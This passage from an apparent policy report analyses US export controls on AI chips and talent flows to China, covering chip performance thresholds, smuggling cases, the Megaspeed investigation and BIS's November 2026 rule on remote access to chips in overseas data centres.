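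### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

People also acquire know-how lawfully, by studying and working abroad. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a Hoover Institution study, traced the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers to find out how much the company owed to such experience. More than half had never left China to study or work, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*. Only 24% had ties to the United States, and 63% of those had spent just one year there. According to the Hoover Institution, 171 of the 201 researchers whose backgrounds could be identified were at Chinese institutions.

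*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, a 2026 update by Johnston and Zegart, gives more weight to researchers' US ties. It identified 80 DeepSeek researchers who had ever had a US affiliation and found them the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. A few highly cited authors can raise such an average considerably, and the median for all DeepSeek researchers was 681. Most of the 80 are now in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States went back, and a longer stay did not make researchers more likely to remain.

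Johnston and Zegart found that 70.3% of the researchers in their sample who had moved between countries ended up in China. This does not show that most Chinese AI researchers return home, because the sample included only people who had worked on papers for a Chinese company and would have missed most researchers who went to California and stayed there. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace instead started with 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American universities and companies in 2019. In 2025 it found 87 of them still at American institutions.

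The figures suggest that China can now train strong AI researchers without American help, while the United States still keeps most of the leading researchers who settle there. DeepSeek probably gained something from the minority of its researchers with American experience, but employment records can't show which methods they learned in the United States or whether they could have learned them in China.

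### The China Initiative and other responses

The China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022, was the largest American attempt to stop such transfers by prosecution. Its stated purpose was to counter economic espionage and other Chinese threats to national security, but many of the cases concerned academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or jobs. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate somewhat understates the strength of the cases, because some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

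Several cases against academics failed. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, of concealing a post at a Beijing university while working on research funded by NASA. The first jury could not agree, and the judge acquitted him (*United States of America v. Anming Hu*, US District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee). In January 2022 the Justice Department dropped its charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, after learning that the grant rules had not required the disclosures at issue.

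The programme also frightened people who were never charged. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, reported a survey of about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent. Some 42% were afraid to conduct research in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving. An advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, collected the responses, so worried scholars may have been more likely to reply. Even so, fear on anything like this scale works against the programme's aim, because a scientist who moves to China takes far more tacit knowledge than a grant form could reveal. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, convicted in 2021 of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme, took a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

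Officials defended the initiative by saying that the threat was real. The Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun, for example, got 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft-engine technology from American companies. When Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen ended the initiative, he said that he had found no sign of prejudice in its cases. But he accepted that grouping them under China's name had created a harmful impression that the Justice Department treated people with ties to China as suspects. His defence is persuasive for cases like Xu's but much weaker for the disclosure cases, in which prosecutors often alleged no theft.

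Prosecutions continued after the name was dropped. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to combat illegal exports of sensitive technology (Adams and Brown, 2026, *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*). Concern about bias has also continued. Ding claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but Chhabria rejected the claim (Law360, *USA v. Ding*).

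Visa limits are meant to act before any theft occurs. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion". CSET estimated that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. Such a rule may deny training to someone who would have used it in a Chinese weapons laboratory. It would have done little to hinder DeepSeek, most of whose researchers never left China, and it could not have applied to engineers who worked for ASML in the Netherlands. A broad ban would also turn away many people who would have stayed in the United States, if Carnegie's figure of 87 out of 100 is representative.

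Research security is narrower and includes requiring scientists to declare foreign funding, vetting people who work on sensitive projects and limiting who can open which files. Tighter limits on copying might have stopped Ding, who spent about a year moving documents out of Google. The Dutch government is drafting rules that would make research institutions screen staff before giving them access to sensitive technology. Screening is less help with the engineers in Shenzhen, who reportedly took their new jobs after retiring from ASML with decades of experience.

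## Chips and the machines that make them

Chips are easier to control than an engineer's know-how because they have to be shipped across a border. Officials can also measure a chip's performance, so American export law sets numerical limits on what a company may send to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed these limits several times since 2022, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that came in just under them.

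### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance: the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives the same result for both. Without that multiplication, a chip would seem twice as powerful whenever its maker quoted the speed for shorter numbers. Nvidia's brochures often list double these speeds because the chip can skip some zeros in a calculation, but the export rules exclude this speedup.

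The score leaves out how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters in training, when thousands of chips share one job. It also leaves out memory speed, which matters when a model writes an answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token (a word or part of a word). If the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes a second, as the H100's does, the chip can read them about 48 times a second. A single user then gets at most about 48 tokens a second, however fast the processor is.

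Approximate figures for the Nvidia chips in the dispute are:

| Chip | Total processing performance | Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

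### From the A100 to the H200

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that reached both a performance score of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. The A100, then Nvidia's standard AI chip, was just above the first limit and exactly at the second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which had slower links but nearly the same processors as the chips they replaced. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and made up for some of the lost link speed with software that let the chips calculate while exchanging data.

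In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so any AI chip for data centres with a score of at least 4,800 needed a licence. It also introduced performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a company could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under the limit, and mounted them side by side. Under the new rule, a chip with a score of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or higher. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres and has a density of about 19.

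Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a density of about 2.9 and a score just below 2,400, the level at which a further set of limits began. It had only 15% of the H100's processing performance, but its memory was faster. It could read the 70-gigabyte model in the example 57 times a second, compared with 48 for the H100. BIS had set no limit on memory speed.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to limit chip exports to most of the world. Some 18 close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. Most other countries got a quota of 790 million points of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s each at 15,800 points per chip. The rule was partly meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, but critics, including Nvidia, argued that the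 quotas would send neutral buyers to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 would need an export licence, which left the company with stock it could not sell. Jin and colleagues cite the resulting multibillion-dollar charge, which Nvidia put at $4.5 billion, as a sign of how badly the controls disrupted the market. The administration changed its mind in July, and in August it began to issue licences after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

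In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose score is more than six times the H20's. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS would consider licences case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200 but not the B200. The chips must pass through an American laboratory for testing, and a 25% tariff applies on the way. Nvidia may send China no more than half as much of a given product as it sells to American customers. Restrictions on companies and universities on the Entity List remain, and buyers must prevent these organisations from using the chips remotely, according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026).

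### What reached China in 2026

The US approved far more H200 chips for sale to China than China let in. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, were allowed to buy up to 75,000 each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the limit at 100,000 each, so the total allowance was roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

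For months, almost no H200 chips reached China. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He included Hong Kong in that assessment, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). But Stan wrote in September that Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips. The August deliveries were probably exceptions, since Beijing was issuing import licences case by case and, as James notes, making companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

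About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is 30 times as many as ByteDance and Tencent had received in August. If Kessler's testimony was also right, nearly all of them arrived in under four months. Chinese companies cannot easily use the chips there because Hong Kong lacks the electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts before cooling.

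Washington still keeps Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China, but in the second half of 2026 Beijing was the main obstacle to sales of the H200. Chinese companies want the chip, but their government does not want to rely more on American technology. Nvidia does not seem to expect a quick change. Its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 assumes no sales of AI chips to Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

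### Counting smuggled chips

Diversion means sending controlled goods on to a user, or for a use, that the licence or the law does not allow. Nobody keeps a register of diverted chips, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. They can add up the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found, which gives a minimum. They can ask dealers in China how much they sell, though dealers may exaggerate. They can also compare a third country's chip imports with what its data centres can hold, though any surplus may be sitting in a warehouse there.

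The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from a 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, so the estimate can support almost any view of how serious the problem is.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. At about $60,000 per chip, including the server, that would be some 17,000 chips, or 67,000 a year at that rate. This is about half the American think tank's median estimate, but the newspaper's figure was a minimum.

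American prosecutions show how the trade works:

- A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case that the Justice Department announced in December 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Others accused in the same investigation allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.
- In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over shipments that included 400 A100s, which had allegedly gone through Malaysia and Thailand. The company they used had been registered as a property business.
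- In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people over about $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in 2025, and that the defendants set up dummy servers to fool inspectors.

If servers cost $50,000 per chip, the $510 million in the New York case would buy about 10,000 chips. A single operation would then have moved as many chips in a few weeks as the think tank's lowest estimate for all of 2024. This makes the low end of the range hard to believe, at least for 2025, but is little help in judging the high end.

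Baptista reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 for Reuters. The management school of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s from a little-known local company in October for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September for 769,800 yuan, or about $36,000 each. CNN separately found that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them within the last few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

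These purchases are tiny, and the records rarely show where the chips came from. Some may have entered China lawfully, since selling A100s to China was legal before October 2022. That does not explain the H200s, which Nvidia launched after the controls began. In January, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts to rent servers with eight H200s each, months before licensed chips arrived in any number. The records don't give the servers' location. If they were in China, somebody had probably smuggled the chips in.

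The price of one of these contracts, more than the number of chips, suggests that restricted chips are not very scarce in China. The school paid 441,700 yuan for eight chips over seven months, which is about 11 yuan, or $1.50, per chip per hour if it could use them around the clock. DeepSeek had assumed $2 an hour for the weaker H800 when it estimated the cost of V3. A university under some of the strictest American restrictions could apparently still rent restricted chips cheaply.

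### Chips that TSMC made for Huawei

Orders placed with TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, were probably a larger leak than smuggling. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in September 2020 because of the foreign direct product rule. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips and found a piece of silicon that TSMC had made. TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American government. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

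CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these pieces, known as dies. Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two of them, so 2 million dies are enough for a million chips, or about 750,000 if a quarter fail during assembly, as CSIS believed they did. The 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 12,800. On that measure, 750,000 of them would equal about 600,000 H100s, more than four times the median estimate for a year's smuggling. Huawei would also have needed enough high-bandwidth memory for them, and it had reportedly built up a stockpile by the time BIS restricted exports of that memory to China in December 2024.

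TSMC had no obvious way to know who was behind the order, because a foundry sees a design and a customer's name but not the finished product. Since January 2025, BIS has therefore required foundries to presume that any processor made with technology of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer is a controlled AI chip, unless an approved designer ordered it or a trusted company packages it and confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Anyone attempting the same deception now has to corrupt an approved company or design a much smaller chip.

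### Selling the machines

China can also buy the equipment and make its own chips. The most important machine is the lithography scanner. The smallest detail it can print on silicon in one exposure is roughly

R = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect, and k depends on how well the factory runs the process. With k at 0.3, an immersion scanner, which shines light of 193 nanometres through a film of water (NA = 1.35), prints details of about 43 nanometres. An EUV scanner, with light of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, gets down to about 12.

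A factory can get finer detail from older machines by printing one layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. SMIC used this method in 2023 to make a seven-nanometre-generation chip for a Huawei phone without EUV. The method is slow, and a small misalignment between passes ruins the chip, so each working chip costs more. But because it works on older machines, a ban on EUV alone leaves China able to make fairly advanced chips.

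Three governments restrict sales of those machines to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from some of those factories. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment, including machines for etching and cleaning silicon. The Dutch government, which already blocked EUV exports to China, began requiring licences for ASML's better immersion scanners in September 2023. A year later it added two older models that the United States was already restricting.

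Chinese factories still buy a great deal of foreign chipmaking equipment. A US House committee found that Chinese companies spent $38 billion on equipment from the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Most of these purchases were legal. Some buyers wanted to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and some were stockpiling because they expected tighter rules. But the same immersion scanner can be used to make both ordinary and advanced chips, and foreign governments have little control over how it is used once it is in China.

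The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to close some of these gaps by pressing allies to restrict more sales. Chris McGuire, a national security official under President Biden, said the latest version was weaker than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that companies are currently allowed to export to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). That would extend the approach of the foreign direct product rule to Dutch and Japanese machines, whether or not their governments agree.

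### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, is meant to make smuggling easier to detect by requiring a way to verify the location of exported chips. The most ambitious method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres.

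The chip is probably much closer than the maximum distance implied by its reply time, because cables do not run straight and the equipment at each end takes time. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Radio signals travel through air 50% faster than light travels through fibre, so a cautious inspector would use a limit of 1,500 kilometres. That is still enough to rule out China for a chip in Singapore, which is more than 1,900 kilometres from the nearest Chinese province. It does not work in Hanoi, about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, where the reply would have to arrive in about a millisecond to rule China out.

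The check therefore needs trusted servers close to the chips. It also depends on the secret key staying inside the hardware, since anyone who extracted it could send replies from somewhere else. A chip that stops replying could be in Shenzhen, but it could also be broken or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. Officials would still have to send someone to look, but they would know which chips to look for first.

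The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not comment. It had already said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software to help data-centre owners track their chips, so the association's doubts about feasibility look weak.

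The stronger commercial objection is that buyers may not trust a chip that reports to a foreign government. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had none. A location check need not let anyone read data or switch off a chip, but a customer cannot easily confirm that it does nothing else. Huawei would presumably use that doubt to sell its own chips.

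Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee approved in March lets the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections instead of location signals. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips back in time, and Rehman notes that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at short notice. The department would also have a year before it had to require anything. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case make the point about inspections hard to dispute.

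### The bills in December 2026

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. It would also stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The January 2026 rule already excludes the B200 from the case-by-case policy, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly prevent the president from allowing Blackwell sales to China, as he did with the H200.

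In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the annual defence bill. Lawmakers tried again in July 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, and Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support grew in early December, after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling, and the company denies wrongdoing.

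On 8 December a senior House Republican released the final text of the defence bill, which included all three measures. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote within days, but as of 9 December none of the measures was law.

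## Renting American chips in third countries

Until 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent the H100 chips they could not lawfully buy. American controls depended on where a chip was and who owned it, and remote access (using a chip over a network without possessing it) does not change its location or owner.

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in Singapore. The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left exporters unsure whether the requirement still applied, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). But a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to a customer in Shanghai.

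This was legal because BIS did not treat remote access to computing power as an export. The agency advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On this view, a customer who logs in to a distant machine receives only the results of a calculation, not a chip or controlled software. This was reasonable for a company renting servers to run its payroll, but when a company uses them to train a model, the result it receives is the model itself.

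The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, published in the Federal Register, required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. A general control for data centres outside China followed ten months later.

### How a rental works

In a typical arrangement, a cloud company in Singapore might buy Nvidia servers and install them in a Malaysian data center whose owner supplies the power and cooling. A developer in Hangzhou then rents several thousand of the chips for a year. Its engineers upload the training text, start the runs and monitor them from Hangzhou. The distance hardly matters, because during training the chips exchange data mostly with each other.

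When training is finished, the developer downloads the weights. Downloading a three-terabyte file, about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes about 40 minutes over a 10-gigabit line. The cloud company can cancel the contract the next day, but the developer keeps the model and can run it on any suitable chips at home, including Huawei's. Rented access is easier to withdraw than a shipped chip, but that advantage lasts only until training is finished.

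The customer may also help pay for the hardware, and the more it pays, the closer renting chips comes to owning them. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Singapore company owned by Alibaba had a financial arrangement with a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the cloud company at the centre of the American investigation.

Nobody has published a reliable total for these rentals. BIS gave no figure when it announced its rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

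Bloomberg, cited by Liang, found that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, and called the company the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At $50,000 to $60,000 per chip, including the server, that would be roughly 77,000 to 92,000 chips, or fewer if many were newer, more expensive models. The figure shows how much hardware one company could gather in the region, but not how much of it Chinese customers used.

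### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began in Singapore in September 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. It took its current name in March 2023, and that November a newly formed company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner. Megaspeed describes itself as a core partner of Nvidia's cloud business in the Asia-Pacific region.

Megaspeed is alleged to have passed restricted Nvidia chips to China. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that more than $7.5 billion worth of chips were allegedly funnelled to Chinese firms through regional subsidiaries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, some of which may have ended in China. These figures and Bloomberg's $4.6 billion measure different things, and none is a count of chips found in China.

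Much of the coverage also blurs a legal distinction. If Megaspeed shipped chips from Malaysia to Shenzhen without a licence, that was diversion, which is a crime. Renting chips kept in Malaysia to Alibaba or ByteDance was lawful at the time, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026), so evidence that Chinese companies used Megaspeed's chips would not be enough to show that it broke the law. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and on 12 November it said that it had hired an American law firm to inventory its processors and check its compliance. An inventory could settle much of this, because the main question is where the chips are.

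A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the best official account of the Megaspeed investigation. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

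What happened next is disputed. Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times account based on unnamed officials. In that account, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

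*US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that other departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the decision lay with Commerce. A wish to protect a criminal investigation could explain some of the delay, because a listing warns the suspect. That explanation is not very convincing for the 17 months after the June 2025 inspection, because Megaspeed already knew by then that it was under investigation.

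On 23 November BIS finally announced the listing of Megaspeed and six other companies:

| Company | Country in the listing | Connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The main company |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Owned by Alibaba |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
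| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Megaspeed subsidiary |

Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by the Regulations, and BIS will refuse applications by default. This can cut off spare parts and software updates as well as new chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, and did not state that any had taken place. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

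The public physical evidence is suggestive but limited. Indonesian officials who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request found unused server racks with no graphics processors in them, according to a Straits Times report that Ang cites. This suggests that nobody installed the chips there, but it does not show whether they went to China, another Megaspeed site or a warehouse. Singapore's police found no offence but barred the former chief executive from re-entering the country, and investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

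According to The Star's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), American authorities had reportedly concluded that the same executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, but Reuters could not verify the allegation. Public Trust Tracker's record, updated on 1 December, lists no public charges. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during the controversy, and the board reinstated him on 23 November.

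### The rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule came a week before the Megaspeed listing. BIS issued it but described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who could not recall another BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS put the rule into force without the usual period of public comment beforehand, but companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

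The main control applies to the chips and does not redefine renting as an export. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, a later change of use also counts, so an operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence if it then rents enough of them to a Chinese customer, even if it had no part in the original export.

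"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 points of total processing performance, the measure of speed and number length that BIS uses for single chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is 95 servers with eight chips each, or about $38 million at $50,000 per chip. The same limit allows about 2,400 A100s or 330 B200s.

These are small numbers for a frontier developer, whose pre-training takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, but an efficient developer could do more with them. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same score as the H100. On 760 such chips, the run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold could still slowly train a model like V3, but could not come close to training the leading models of late 2026.

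BIS also counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Suppose an operator has two sites in Malaysia, each renting 500 H100s to Chinese customers. Each site has 7.9 million points, which is below the limit, but if the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

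Data centres that were already above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they may "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS's main leverage over data centres with chips already installed is its ability to restrict their supply of the next generation.

The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Sellers do not need this licence if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, though these shipments must be reported monthly. A Malaysian competitor of Amazon therefore needs a licence for chips that Amazon can import into Malaysia without one.

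BIS also tightened the checks on foundries. The new rule gives designers without approved or authorised status fewer ways to overcome the 2025 presumption that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. According to Stan, the changes cover designers in the countries that now face licences. They make it harder to repeat the Sophgo order through a new design company in a country such as Malaysia.

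### Objections from operators, governments and lawyers

Malaysian data-centre stocks fell on news of the rule, with MN Holdings down by as much as 19% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Garekar writes that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom and create two classes of operator, with American cloud companies exempt from the licensing that local and other foreign rivals face. The exemption makes some sense as security policy, because Washington can inspect and punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. It also favours American business, which will make it harder to persuade host governments that diversion is the only concern.

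Operators must also find out who ultimately owns their customers, including any shell companies. Serene Nah, who runs Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific business, was cautious in public, stressing that the rule was still interim.

None of the host governments has defended the trade that the rule restricts. Singapore's ministries said they did not condone companies using an association with the country to evade other countries' laws, but they also began talks with Washington about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. Malaysia's trade ministry had started checking with customs before the rule came out whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country. A Thai vice-minister promised closer scrutiny of data centres, and Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. These governments have reason to be cautious, since the United States may impose import restrictions or further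 licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

Singapore's home affairs ministry complains that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help Singapore's investigations despite repeated requests, especially over the American server maker Super Micro. The joint inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025 shows that the two countries could work together when Washington wanted information.

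The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". If BIS now treats some of those rentals as violations, data-centre owners could face penalties for business that the agency's advice of 2009 and 2014 appeared to allow. The firm also expects disputes over how to calculate the threshold and when two sites count as linked. Foreign products with only a little American content often escape the Regulations, but the data-centre control sets no minimum share, so a controlled American chip remains controlled even inside a foreign-made server.

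### Ways around the rule

A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected data centres and have 14,000 chips without any site reaching the threshold. This would not work well for pre-training, because the chips must exchange data constantly. Connecting the sites would probably make them linked data centres. But it would work for answering users' questions or running many small experiments, since each site can do its share alone. The rule is therefore better at its stated aim of keeping Chinese companies from training advanced models than at limiting how much those companies can use such models.

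Small rentals may also matter for military research. Northwestern Polytechnical University, the blacklisted institution in Xi'an, signed contracts in January to rent 16 H200s. Even if those chips were outside China, they would amount to only about 2% of the threshold.

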